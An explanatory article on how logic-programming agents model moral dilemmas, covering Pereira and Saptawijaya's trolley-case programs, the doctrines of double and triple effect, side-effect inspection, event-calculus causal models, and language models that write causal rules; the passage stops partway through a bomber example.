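# How logic-based agents weigh moral decisions by inspecting their consequences

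## Background: logic programs, hypothetical actions and the trolley cases

A logic-based agent is a computer program that makes decisions by deriving conclusions from written rules. In one approach to machine ethics, the field that tries to give artificial agents some capacity for moral decisions, the agent treats each available action as a hypothesis, derives its consequences, and chooses among the results by explicit rules. Luís Moniz Pereira, a computer scientist at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and Ari Saptawijaya of the Universitas Indonesia developed this method for moral dilemmas from 2007 on. They tested it on cases from the trolley problem, a family of invented dilemmas in which someone can save five people through an action that leads to one other person's death.

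The simplest of these is the Bystander case. A trolley whose conductor has fainted is heading for five people on the track, and the banks are too steep for them to get off in time. Hank is standing next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto a parallel side track, where a man is standing with his back turned. The man will die if Hank throws the switch, and the five will die if he does not.

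*Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, describes how an agent in Hank's place could decide whether to throw the switch. The agent supposes that it throws the switch and, separately, that it only watches. From what it knows about the tracks and the people, it derives that throwing the switch would kill one person and save five, while watching would leave five to die. It discards any supposition that leads to something its rules forbid, then ranks the rest. In this case the rules forbid neither action, so the agent throws the switch because one death is fewer than five. It can do this without having met the situation before, but someone must have written down that a man on the side track dies if the trolley goes there, which killings to forbid, and that fewer deaths are better.

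### Rules, suppositions and constraints

A logic program is a set of rules of the form "this holds if those hold". Here is one from the Bystander program:

```
kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.
```

The arrow means "if", the commas mean "and", and the capital X stands for any individual. One person dies, then, if some X is human, X is on the side track, and the trolley turns onto the side track. A rule without conditions is a fact:

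```
on_side(john).
```

Add the facts that John is human and that the trolley turns, and the computer derives `kill(1)`.

Conditions can also be negative. In a variant of the Footbridge case, where either a man or a rock is standing next to the agent, the program contains this rule:

```
stand_near(john) <- not stand_near(rock).
```

The "not" is default negation, which treats a statement as false when nothing in the program makes it true. With no information about the rock, the computer concludes that John is there. If the fact that the rock is there is added to the program, this rule no longer yields that conclusion. In classical deduction, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but moral rules with exceptions need conclusions that can be withdrawn when an exception applies. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Computational Modelling of Morality*, name default negation as the tool for such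 exceptions.

The same program also contains the mirror image of that rule, which puts the rock next to the agent if John is not there. Each conclusion now depends on the absence of the other, so simple derivation cannot begin. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed the stable model in 1988 to solve this problem. One guesses a set of true statements, uses the guess to settle every "not", and derives whatever follows from the simplified rules. If the derivation returns exactly the guess, the guess is a stable model. If the guess is that only John is there, the rule for the rock drops out, the rule for John loses its condition and becomes a fact, and the derivation returns John alone, as guessed. The guess that only the rock is there passes in the same way. The guess that both are there fails because both rules drop out and nothing follows. The guess that neither is there also fails,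 because both then follow. The program therefore has two stable models, each a complete description of one of the situations it covers.

An abducible is a statement the program may assume true or false. In the moral programs it is usually an action:

```
expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.
```

If there is a side track, the agent may assume that it throws the switch, unless another rule supplies an expectation to the contrary. Making such assumptions is a form of abduction, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to go from a symptom to a disease that would explain it. The same procedure can start from a goal instead of a symptom and find actions the agent could take to reach it. A consistent set of assumed actions that meets the agent's goal and constraints is a candidate decision (an "abductive solution" in the papers). That set and everything that follows from it form a scenario (an "abductive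 stable model").

Integrity constraints exclude scenarios. They are rules whose conclusion is falsity, written `falsum`:

```
falsum <- intentional_killing.
```

This line rules out any scenario that contains an intentional killing. Other rules must define intentional killing, and changing that definition switches the programs from one moral doctrine to another.

### From toothache to trolleys

The logic programming tools used here to model moral decisions were developed for purposes other than ethics. Abductive logic programming joins a logic program to a set of abducibles and a set of integrity constraints, and Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a 1998 handbook chapter on it by Antonis Kakas, Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni. In 2006 Gonçalo Lopes and Pereira built on it with a system called ACORDA, Portuguese for "wake up". *Prospective Logic Programming with ACORDA* describes a program meant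 to look ahead into its own possible futures and prefer some of them to others. Its worked example is a dental patient who feels pain when the dentist taps a tooth. The hypotheses are a lesion at the root and two kinds of fracture. X-rays, a check for loose teeth and a measurement of the gums could then eliminate all but one.

ACORDA already had two kinds of preference, which the moral programs inherited. An a priori preference applies while the system is generating hypotheses, for example when a symptom makes one cause more relevant than another. An a posteriori preference applies afterwards, to the consequences derived from each hypothesis. A moral agent's hypotheses are its own possible actions, so the agent uses a posteriori preferences to choose between actions by what they lead to.

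Pereira and Saptawijaya published their first moral programs in 2007. One paper covered the whole set of trolley cases. A shorter one, *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, covered only Bystander, with the preference rules in a more readable notation. The longer paper reappeared in 2011 as *Modeling Morality with Prospective Logic*, a chapter in a collection on machine ethics. In 2016 they brought their work together in a book, *Programming Machine Ethics*. Its chapter *Modeling morality using logic programming* describes the three systems they had by then: ACORDA handles moral permissibility, Probabilistic EPA handles actions about which the evidence is uncertain, and QUALM handles counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) and changes in the moral rules.

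In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a condensed report of the book, Saptawijaya and Pereira write that they aim only to show that logic programming can express these moral views and dilemmas, not to defend the views or resolve the dilemmas. When one of their programs returns the expected verdict, this is evidence that the encoding is faithful, but not that the verdict is right.

### The six trolley cases

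Foot (1967) introduced the trolley problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, onto another, where there is one. Later writers gave the choice to people outside the vehicle. Pereira and Saptawijaya take six such cases from Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007), which proposes that people judge actions by unconscious rules, much as they judge sentences by an unconscious grammar. In all six, five people die if the agent does nothing, and acting saves them but one man dies.

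| Case | What the agent can do | What protects the five | Where the man is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Hank throws a switch | The trolley leaves for a parallel side track | On the side track |
| Footbridge | Ian shoves a heavy man off a footbridge | The man's body stops the trolley | Next to Ian |
| Loop Track | Ned throws a switch that sends the trolley onto a looping side track | The man's heavy body slows it, and the five escape | On the loop |
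| Man-in-front | Oscar throws a switch that sends the trolley temporarily onto a side track | A heavy object slows it, and the five escape | In front of the object |
| Drop Man | Victor throws a switch that drops a heavy man into the trolley's path | The man's body stops the trolley | On a footbridge above the track |
| Collapse Bridge | Walter throws a switch that collapses a footbridge into the trolley's path | The fallen bridge stops the trolley | On the footbridge |

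The cases are most useful when compared in pairs. Ned and Oscar each kill one man by throwing a switch. Without the man on the track, Oscar's heavy object would still slow the trolley, but Ned's rescue would fail. Victor and Walter differ in the same way, since Walter's bridge would stop the trolley even with nobody on it. Drop Man also helps in interpreting Footbridge, which differs from Bystander in two ways: Ian uses the man's body, and he has to touch him to do it. Victor uses the man's body without touching anyone, so Drop Man separates these two factors.

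Mikhail's subjects mostly accepted the action in Bystander, Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge and rejected it in the other three cases. A program that only counted deaths would treat all six alike, because each weighs one death against five.

### Double effect and triple effect

The doctrine of double effect distinguishes those two groups of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that killing an attacker in self-defence can be lawful if one intends only to save one's own life and uses no more force than necessary. In Foot's modern form of the distinction, a person strictly intends whatever they aim at, as an end or as a means, and may foresee other consequences without intending them. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm one merely foresees when it would be wrong to cause the same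 harm intentionally.

Foot compares the tram driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both must choose between one life and five. If the man on the track survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not get out and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs the innocent man to die, so if the hanging fails, he must find another way to kill him.

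Pereira and Saptawijaya encode the psychologist Marc Hauser's version of the doctrine of double effect, which permits harming someone as the foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good, but not as an intended means to that good. This compresses the traditional statements, which usually have four conditions. In Joseph Mangan's formulation, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the act must be good or indifferent in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the harm. Under the last condition, lack of intent does not by itself excuse a foreseen harm, so throwing Hank's switch to save a parked bicycle would be impermissible. An agent that follows the doctrine must therefore check how the harm comes about and weigh it against the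 good.

Foot gave up the doctrine of double effect in the same paper. She came to think that the cases depend on negative duties (not to injure) and positive duties (to bring aid). The driver faces two negative duties and should do the least injury. The judge would have to injure someone to bring aid, and the duty to aid is generally weaker. By this reasoning, Hank is closer to the judge than to the driver because he is not driving the trolley, and Foot called the general question of injuring some to aid others "open to dispute". The Bystander program encodes double effect, which permits throwing the switch, but a program built on Foot's own view might not permit it.

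In Loop Track, the man's body saves the five, so double effect forbids throwing the switch. Mikhail's subjects agreed, but Pereira and Saptawijaya, citing Otsuka's *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (2008), note that diverting the trolley in this case seems permissible to most moral philosophers. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the case, asked what difference an extra bit of track could make.

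Kamm (2007), in *Intricate Ethics*, answers with the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occur from acting *because* it will occur. She gives the example of hosts who want to have fun but would not give a party if they had to clean up alone. They foresee that their guests will feel indebted and help, so they give the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel so. In the loop case, the agent turns the trolley to get it away from the five. This creates a new problem because the track leads back to them, but the man on the track will stop the trolley. The agent therefore turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. Kamm adds that such an agent need not be willing to give the trolley an extra push if it seemed about to miss the man. The doctrine still forbids pushing the man in the footbridge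 case, since Ian does so in order that the trolley hit him.

Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, doubts that the party and the loop are alike. Guests who clean up protect the fun from being spoiled, and the fun is a separate thing. The loop fits this pattern only if the agent aims to keep the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*, and nobody has that aim, because being hit from behind is just as lethal. If the aim is simply to keep the five alive, hitting the man looks like a means to it. The objection is strong, and it bears on any program that permits Loop Track on Kamm's grounds, because the programmer has to decide where one problem ends and the next begins.

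### Bans, preferences and utilities

Double effect combines a prohibition with a weighing of consequences, and a program can express the two in different ways. The prohibition is an integrity constraint, which removes a scenario because of what it contains, regardless of the alternatives. A prohibited scenario would stay prohibited even if there were five hundred people on the main track instead of five. If every scenario violates a prohibition, the agent is left with no decision.

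Preferences rank one scenario above another, but they need not specify by how much and may leave some pairs unranked. A numerical utility gives every scenario a number, which ranks all of them (ties aside) and also measures the distances between them. The distances matter when outcomes are uncertain. If we know only that one death is better than five, we can't tell whether one certain death is better than an even chance of five. If utility is the number of deaths with a minus sign, the certain death is better, because the gamble causes two and a half deaths on average.

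Saptawijaya and Pereira match bans to deontological judgment, which rules out certain ways of acting whatever good they would do, and a posteriori preferences to utilitarian judgment, which favours the greater overall good. They allow a posteriori preferences to rest on either qualitative rules or a utility function. In the trolley programs, the utility function counts deaths, and the preference rules use only the order of the counts, so they treat five deaths against one the same as two against one. A very large penalty in such a count cannot replace a ban, because enough lives on the other side will outweigh any finite penalty. In Footbridge, the count would favour shoving the man, which causes one death instead of five. The ban removes that scenario before any counting starts, and because there is nothing else to shove, the agent can only watch.

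## Generating the candidate decisions and deriving their consequences

An agent that weighs actions by their consequences first needs a list of possible actions and a way to derive the consequences of each. Pereira and Saptawijaya's Bystander program provides both in fifteen lines, not counting the ban on intentional killing and the rules that rank the outcomes.

### The Bystander program line by line

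Three facts set the scene: there is a side track, John is on it, and John is human. Four lines then cover doing nothing. The first, `expect(watching)`, makes watching available to the agent, and the next two work out where it leads:

```
train_straight <- consider(watching).
end(die(5)) <- train_straight.
```

If the agent watches, the trolley goes straight on, which ends in five deaths. The fourth line derives the statement `observed_end` from any such ending, to record that the scenario has reached one.

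The word `consider` marks an action that the agent has assumed. Pereira, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2011), in *Inspecting and Preferring Abductive Models*, spell out how it depends on `expect`:

```
consider(A) <- expect(A), not expect_not(A), abduce(A).
```

The letter A stands for any action, and `expect_not(A)` means that there is an expectation against it. Two more rules define `abduce(A)` and `abduce_not(A)`, each of which holds if the other fails. These two rules give one stable model in which the agent takes the action and another in which it does not, just as the earlier loop put either John or the rock on the footbridge.

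Two of the lines for throwing the switch are familiar from the background section: the one that makes the action available if there is a side track, and the rule for `kill(1)`. Two others connect the action to its ending:

```
turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).
```

Throwing the switch turns the trolley, and the rule for `kill(1)` then derives one death, because John is on the side track. The ending has two parts, one for the action's purpose, saving the men, and one for its harm, killing N people. The prefix `ni` stands for "not intentional", which matters when the program applies the doctrine of double effect. A last line derives `observed_end` from this two-part ending as well.

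Two more lines make the actions mutually exclusive, and an integrity constraint requires every scenario to reach an ending:

```
exclusive(throwing_switch,decide).
exclusive(watching,decide).
falsum <- not observed_end.
```

With two actions there are four combinations, and these lines remove two of them.

| Assumed actions | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Removed, because there is no ending |
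| Both | The trolley goes straight and also turns | Removed, because the actions exclude each other |
| Watching | Five people die | Kept |
| Throwing the switch | The trolley turns, John dies, the five live | Kept |

The constraint on endings prevents the agent from escaping the dilemma by assuming nothing. If the agent neither watches nor throws the switch, nothing in the program makes anyone die, so by default negation nobody does. The ranking rules compare endings, so they could not reject this scenario, which would have no ending.

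The constraint mentions `observed_end` instead of the endings themselves because `observed_end` has no variables, so a Prolog-style search can safely negate it. The two endings have different shapes, and a negated condition with an unfilled variable, such as `not end(X)`, can make the search break down, which logic programmers call floundering.

Two scenarios remain, and the ranking rules then keep the one in which the agent throws the switch.

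### Preferences that apply before the consequences

Expectations narrow the agent's choices before it looks at any outcome. They can also depend on other actions. In one variant of Loop Track, the program lets the agent shove a man onto the looping track only if the track is empty and the agent has already thrown the switch.

A priori preferences go further and let one available action displace another. The example that Pereira and colleagues use is a woman called Claire, who drinks either tea or coffee but not both. She prefers coffee when she is sleepy, and she doesn't drink coffee when her blood pressure is high:

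```
expect(tea).
expect(coffee).
expect_not(coffee) <- blood_pressure_high.
coffee ≺ tea <- sleepy.
```

Another line limits Claire to one drink. If the goal is to drink something and she is neither sleepy nor ill, the candidate decisions are tea and coffee.

The preference `coffee ≺ tea` means that if the program assumes tea, it must also assume coffee, provided coffee is available. If Claire is sleepy, assuming tea requires assuming coffee too, which breaks the limit of one drink, so the tea decision fails. Assuming coffee does not require assuming tea, so the coffee decision survives. If her blood pressure is also high, coffee is no longer available, so tea no longer requires it and becomes the only candidate decision.

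Somebody who knew what coffee does to Claire's blood pressure turned that effect into a condition on the action, so the program never derives it. This is quick, and it works well when a single fact settles whether an action is acceptable.

A priori preferences work badly when they concern a result that many actions can produce. If Claire wanted to avoid a sleepless night, a priori rules would have to name every drink that causes one and every combination of drinks that causes one only together. Pereira and colleagues argue that the number of such rules soon becomes unmanageable, and that rules for different aims can contradict one another and eliminate whole scenarios. An a posteriori preference needs only one rule, "prefer scenarios without a sleepless night", but the agent can apply it only after deriving each decision's consequences.

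### Why the combinations multiply

The loop between `abduce` and `abduce_not` gives every action two possible states. If nothing else restricts them, n actions give 2^n combinations. Ten actions give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion.

Ten actions can be combined in 1,024 ways. Expectations reduce this number by excluding actions that don't make sense in the situation. If only five of the ten make sense, 32 combinations remain. Mutual exclusion also reduces the number, since an agent that must choose exactly one of ten actions has ten options instead of 1,024.

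The other remedy is to start from the goal and ignore any action that is irrelevant to it. Stable models make this difficult because a rule can affect statements unrelated to it. The rule `odd <- not odd` is an example. If we assume `odd` is true, the rule is removed and nothing supports the assumption. If we assume `odd` is false, the rule makes it true. Neither assumption works, so adding this rule to the Bystander program would leave it with no stable model, even though the rule is unrelated to the rest of the program. A solver for stable models therefore has to decide whether each statement in the program is true, including whether the agent takes actions that are irrelevant to its goal.

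The well-founded semantics, another way of interpreting logic programs, allows a third value, "undefined". It can leave `odd` undefined and still answer questions about the trolley from the rules relevant to it. Pereira and colleagues combine this semantics with stable models. A Prolog system called XSB works backwards from the goal and the integrity constraints under the well-founded semantics, collecting the actions it encounters. It leaves these actions undefined and passes the small program that remains to Smodels, a solver for stable models. If the agent has thirty possible actions and only three are relevant to the goal or the constraints, Smodels has eight combinations to consider.

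### Inspection

Working backwards from a goal has a drawback for an agent that cares about consequences. The search visits the rules that lead to the goal, and an action's side effects usually lie elsewhere. Pereira and Pinto, in *Inspecting Side-Effects of Abduction in Logic Programs*, illustrate this with a thirsty agent who can drink water or beer:

```
falsum <- thirsty, not drink.
drink <- drink_water.
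drink <- drink_beer.
drunk <- drink_beer.
unsafe_drive <- drunk.
use_glass <- drink.
wet_glass <- use_glass.
```

The agent is thirsty, so the constraint forces it to drink something. A backward search from `drink` finds the water and the beer but never reaches the rule about getting drunk.

Forward reasoning starts from the assumption of beer and derives everything that follows: the agent drinks, uses a glass, wets the glass, gets drunk and cannot drive safely. But an agent deciding whether to drive doesn't need to know that the glass gets wet, and in a larger program most of the derived statements would be just as irrelevant. Pereira and Pinto remark that an action has virtually infinitely many consequences, most of them irrelevant to the choice. An agent with many candidate decisions also has to derive the irrelevant consequences again for each one.

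They propose reasoning backwards again, this time from the consequences that appear in the preferences. The search goes from `unsafe_drive` to `drunk` and then to `drink_beer`, and leaves out the glass.

An ordinary backward search would give the wrong answer here. Suppose the agent has decided to drink water and wants to know whether driving would then be unsafe. The search reaches `drink_beer` and assumes it, because it is an action the agent may assume. It then concludes that driving is unsafe, but this follows from the added beer, not from the decision to drink water.

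Inspection prevents this. The programmer wraps the consequence in the word `inspect`, and the system creates a second copy of the relevant rules:

```
inspect(unsafe_drive) <- inspect(drunk).
inspect(drunk) <- abduced(drink_beer).
```

The statement `abduced(drink_beer)` is a marker showing that the conclusion depends on the beer, but it does not add the beer to the plan. Once the search has a complete candidate decision, it compares the markers with the actions that the agent has assumed for other reasons. The inspection succeeds if the agent has chosen beer, because the marker then has a match. If the agent has chosen water instead, the inspection fails, so drinking water does not make driving unsafe.

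The order of the choices does not matter because the comparison comes at the end. Pereira and colleagues give the example of a gourmet who has red wine with meat and white wine with fish. The program can pick a Merlot before it has picked the main course, leave a marker for meat, and drop the Merlot if the main course turns out to be fish.

Inspections can contain other inspections, so Pereira and Pinto keep a counter of how many are open. The system may assume new actions only when the counter is zero. An on-off switch would fail because closing an inner inspection would allow new assumptions while the outer one was still running.

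The ordinary integrity constraint `falsum <- unsafe_drive` rules out beer from the start, even if the agent has no intention of driving. Pereira and Pinto replace it with `falsum <- inspect(unsafe_drive)`, which checks the agent's existing assumptions without adding new ones. This may still be too strict. In the definition that Pereira and colleagues give, assuming an action always makes its marker true, so a scenario with beer would violate the new constraint as well. An agent that is willing to drink beer and not drive should use inspection in a query instead of a constraint. In *Side-Effect Inspection for Decision Making*, Pereira and Pinto describe a query that first finds a way to reach the goal and then inspects the side effect. Both drinks stay available, and the agent decides whether to drive once it knows which one it has chosen.

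Inspection also restricts which explanations the program can use. In another of their examples, smoke can come from a fire or from tear gas, and the police use tear gas only to contain riots. With an ordinary rule, the program could explain any smoke by assuming tear gas. With `inspect(tear_gas)` in the rule, tear gas explains the smoke only if the program has already assumed that the police used it to contain a riot. In the trolley cases, Pereira and Saptawijaya use inspection to distinguish a man already on the looping track from one the agent would have to put there, which lets them separate triple effect from double effect.

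### Consequences that nobody wrote down

Inspection saves work because the programmer names the consequences that matter. The agent doesn't look for a consequence the programmer leaves out, and even if it did, it couldn't find one that no rule leads to.

This happens easily in the Bystander program. If John is removed from the side track, the choice should be trivial, since throwing the switch saves five people and kills nobody. But the ending for this action requires `kill(N)` for some number N, and without John the program derives no such statement, not even `kill(0)`. The scenario therefore has no ending, the constraint on endings removes it, and the agent lets the five people die. If John is put back and a second person is placed next to him, the program still derives only `kill(1)`, because deriving the same statement twice adds nothing. The facts don't list the five people on the main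 track, who appear only as the number in `die(5)`.

A programmer who noticed these faults could repair them, and they don't affect the case for which Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the program. But they support an objection to this line of work in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019): the programmer states how an action relates to its consequences, rather than the program inferring it. Each case then needs its own program, which is redundant and invites inconsistencies.

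Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia had made the same complaint four years earlier in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015). They added that the programmer also supplies part of the moral judgment, since the ending includes the label that marks a killing as intentional or unintentional.

The objection is about half right. The program infers John's death from where he is standing and where the trolley goes, but it does not infer that the five survive, how many people die, or whether anyone intends the death.

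Missing actions are a harder problem than missing consequences. The man on the side track has his back turned, so Hank might shout to him, but the program has no rule for shouting, so no scenario includes it. ACORDA lets an agent query outside sources, such as sensors or other agents, and then reason again using the answers. This can supply a missing fact, such as whether the side track is empty, but it can't supply a missing action unless someone has written a rule that makes the action available.

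### Deriving the outcome from general causal rules

Berreby and colleagues answer their own objection with a model that describes events without moral terms. They use the event calculus, a logical formalism that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 for reasoning about how events change the world over time. It has events, such as a crash, and fluents, which are properties that can change, such as being alive. The programmer specifies what must hold for each event to occur and which fluents it starts or ends. Some events are actions, while others occur automatically as soon as their conditions hold.

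Their trolley world divides the tracks into numbered sections. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, another is on a bridge, and the train starts on section 0 of the main track. A train on a section runs on to the next one. If a train and a group of people are on the same section, there is a crash, which stops the train and kills the group. The switch moves the train to the side track and does nothing else. From these rules the solver derives what happens when the agent throws it:

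| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent throws the switch | The train is on side section 0 |
| 1 | The train runs on | It reaches side section 1 |
| 2 | The train runs on | It reaches side section 2 |
| 3 | The train runs on | It reaches side section 3 |
| 4 | The train crashes into the person there | One person dies |

The program infers that throwing the switch kills someone, as no rule states this directly. If the side track were empty, the same rules would produce no crash there. When Berreby and colleagues swap the numbers of people on the two tracks, their program forbids throwing the switch because doing so would kill more people than it saves.

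The rescue of the five is harder to derive because it consists of something not happening. The model traces actual consequences through events that occurred, and hypothetical consequences through events that would have occurred if their conditions had held. An event prevents a crash if it removes a condition in the chain leading to the crash, the other conditions for the crash hold, and the crash does not occur by another route. Throwing the switch takes the train off the main track, the five are still standing on section 4, and no train reaches them. The solver can therefore derive that throwing the switch prevented the crash, whereas the Bystander program simply includes `save_men`.

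This is an advance, but people still write the causal rules, which can also have gaps. In the derivation that Berreby and colleagues print, the train runs forward along the main track at time 0 while the switch is moving it to the side track, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. The program then cancels the run along the main track, which removes the extra train, and reaches the intended verdict. The list of actions is also as fixed as before. The rule for choosing requires the agent either to throw the switch or to push the person off the bridge, which excludes doing nothing, one of the two options in the original dilemma.

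### Who or what caused the death

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), again including Bourgne and Ganascia, continue this work in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*. They criticise two shortcuts that programs use to connect actions with deaths.

One shortcut makes the death a direct effect of the action, so that pulling the lever kills the man in the same sense as shooting him would. A program that then checks whether the action is bad in itself will classify it as bad. The other shortcut compares the world before and after the action and attributes every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the trolley turns, this comparison wrongly attributes the death to the person at the switch. The Bystander program would make this mistake as well, since its rule for killing checks only whether a human is on the side track,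 and the crash rule in the 2015 model does not check that the victims are still alive.

Sarmiento and colleagues want the lever to affect only the trolley's movement, and a definition of causation to connect that movement to the death. The obvious definition, that an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, fails when two actions occur together and either alone would have been enough. In their example, a loudspeaker factory and a factory that makes life-saving medicines both discharge waste into a lake that supplies a village, and either discharge alone is enough to make the water untreatable. If both factories start up at the same moment, the village would still have lost its water if only one of them had started, so by this definition neither factory caused the harm.

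They use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without it. The loudspeaker discharge and the medicine discharge both pass, because each was enough, together with the state of the lake, to make the water untreatable. Both factories therefore count as causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts hours earlier, the water is already untreatable when the medicine discharge arrives, so only the loudspeaker factory counts.

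Applying the test to a chain of events requires a link from each event to the next. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) uses the same definitions, under which one event is an actual cause of another if it is a NESS cause of whatever triggers the other. In the trolley case, throwing the switch causes the trolley to be on the man's section of track, which triggers the crash that kills him. Throwing the switch therefore causes his death indirectly, through the trolley.

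Sarmiento and colleagues translate the definition into a logic program and prove that the program finds exactly the causes that satisfy the definition. They also allow several events at once, whereas the 2015 model allows only one automatic event at a time. Their proof assumes that the outcome of every event is certain, and it takes the causal rules as given. If the rule about polluted water is missing, the program will report that neither factory caused anything, which is correct under the rules it has.

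### Letting language models write the rules

Researchers have begun to use language models to supply the causal knowledge that these agents need. In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) asked a model to read a puzzle in plain English, list the relevant common-sense knowledge, and turn it into causal laws for a solver. For a river-crossing puzzle, the model supplied the unstated fact that crossing changes where the boat is, then wrote it as a law of the form "crossing causes a new location". The solver ran the program, and the model used the results to revise it.

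On 17 versions of the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, the combined system solved seven without help. The other ten needed an average of 3.1 manual corrections. Across all 30 problems in the study, Ishay and Lee found 42 faults in the final programs. Twenty-five were in the rules, and in 12 cases a necessary rule was missing. Revision had reduced badly formed declarations from 11 to one, but missing rules only from 16 to 12. This difference makes sense because a solver rejects a badly formed line, while a program with a missing rule may still run and give a wrong answer. The error counts are out of date, since the model was o1-preview, from September 2024, and current models are far stronger, but the solver cannot detect a missing rule whichever model writes the program.

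Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, use a version of the event calculus, the formalism that Berreby and colleagues chose. Their method, genRTEC, has a language model turn a short description of each concept into rules that a computer can run. They tried it on protocols for argument, negotiation and voting, and on four other areas, including maritime surveillance and clinical guidelines. They report high accuracy, and for two intricate descriptions from the argument protocol, the model generated rules identical to the handwritten ones.

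How far the model addresses the objection about handwritten consequences depends on its task. In genRTEC, the model translates descriptions that already contain the conditions and effects. This helps a doctor or a lawyer who cannot write logic programs, but whoever writes the description must still think of every condition and effect. Comparing the model's output with handwritten rules cannot reveal a consequence that the human experts also overlooked. Ishay and Lee require more of their model, which has to supply knowledge that the puzzle does not state.

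Work on moral dilemmas has so far used language models for other parts of the task. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model extracts dilemmas from a text and encodes the facts and two competing duties for a logic solver. The model is prompted for duties that contradict each other where possible, but not for the effects of the available actions. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) gives a model a dilemma with a list of actions and prompts it for the consequences of each in at most two sentences. An agent like the one in the Bystander program would still need those sentences translated into rules before it could inspect them. The list of actions comes with the dilemma, so if it leaves out shouting to the man on the track, the model is not asked what shouting would do.

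## Ruling out harm that is used as a means

After deriving the consequences of each candidate decision, the agent uses the rule `falsum <- intentional_killing` to exclude scenarios that involve intentional killing, then ranks the rest. Whether this reproduces the doctrine of double effect depends on how the program determines that a killing is intentional. Pereira and Saptawijaya first used a label to mark intentional killings, and later a test that infers intention from causal rules.

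### The label in the Footbridge program

In the Footbridge program, Ian can shove whatever is standing next to him onto the track. Anything heavy on the track stops the trolley. A human on the track dies, which gives `kill(1)`, while a rock gives `kill(0)`. The ending then depends on what stopped the trolley. If it was a human, this rule applies:

```
end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
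```

A matching rule for inanimate objects gives an ending with `ni_kill(N)` instead. The prefix `i` stands for "intentional", and one more rule connects it to the ban:

```
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y)).
```

If Ian shoves John, a human stops the trolley. The scenario then ends in `i_kill(1)`, so the constraint deletes it. In a variant by Pereira and Saptawijaya, a rock is also within reach. Shoving the rock ends in `ni_kill(0)`, so the agent shoves it.

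The label depends on whether the thing that stops the trolley is human, which is a fair stand-in for using a person as a means. But the programmer had to see that connection and write it into the rule. If the rule for humans contained `ni_kill` instead of `i_kill`, the physical facts would be the same, but the constraint would delete nothing, and the agent would shove John because one death is fewer than five.

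The stand-in can also give the wrong verdict. In Man-in-front, a man called Jack stands in front of the rock that will slow the trolley. The program lists the rock as heavy and on the side track, but it lists Jack only as human and in front of the rock. If a more thorough programmer also listed Jack as heavy and on the side track, the rules would derive that Jack slows the trolley. They would then label his death intentional and forbid throwing the switch, even though the rock would have saved the five without him.

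### A man already on the loop, or pushed there

In Loop Track, the man's body stops the trolley, so the same kind of label forbids throwing the switch under double effect. For the doctrine of triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya use the variant in which the agent can push a man onto an empty loop after throwing the switch. Two mirror-image rules produce one situation with a man already on the loop and one with the loop empty.

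| The loop | What the agent does | Ending | Ban under triple effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is on it | Watches | Five die | Keeps it |
| A man is on it | Throws the switch | `standing_hitting`: the man dies, the five live | Keeps it |
| Empty | Watches | Five die | Keeps it |
| Empty | Throws the switch | The trolley comes back round and five die | Keeps it |
| Empty | Throws the switch and shoves a man | `placing_hitting`: the man dies, the five live | Deletes it |

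The program defines intentional killing as the ending `placing_hitting`. After the ranking, the agent throws the switch if the man is already on the loop and watches if the loop is empty.

The reason for treating the two deaths differently is that inspection cannot add new actions. If the man is already standing on the loop, the agent finds by inspection that throwing the switch alone leaves an obstacle in the trolley's path. If he isn't, the agent finds no obstacle and can put one there only by assuming a further action, shoving the man. Pereira and Saptawijaya take this as the difference between acting because the trolley will hit the man and acting in order to make it hit him.

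Inspection approximates Kamm's doctrine, which concerns what the agent is aiming at, by checking whether the agent had to put the man in the trolley's path. An agent that threw the switch hoping to hit the man would pass this check, because the man is already on the loop and the program does not represent the agent's hopes.

### Asking what would have happened without the harm

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya don't label a harm as a means or a side effect, but test whether the agent would still have reached its goal if the harm had not occurred. If not, the harm was a means to the goal, and the doctrine of double effect forbids the action. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

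They try this on two bombers from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Both kill the same number of civilians and both end the war. With the abbreviations spelled out, the terror bomber's program is:

```
war_ends <- enemy_terrorised.
enemy_terrorised <- civilians_killed.
civilians_killed <- civilian_target_bombed.
civilian_target_bombed <- terror_bombing.
```

The tactical bomber's program is:

```
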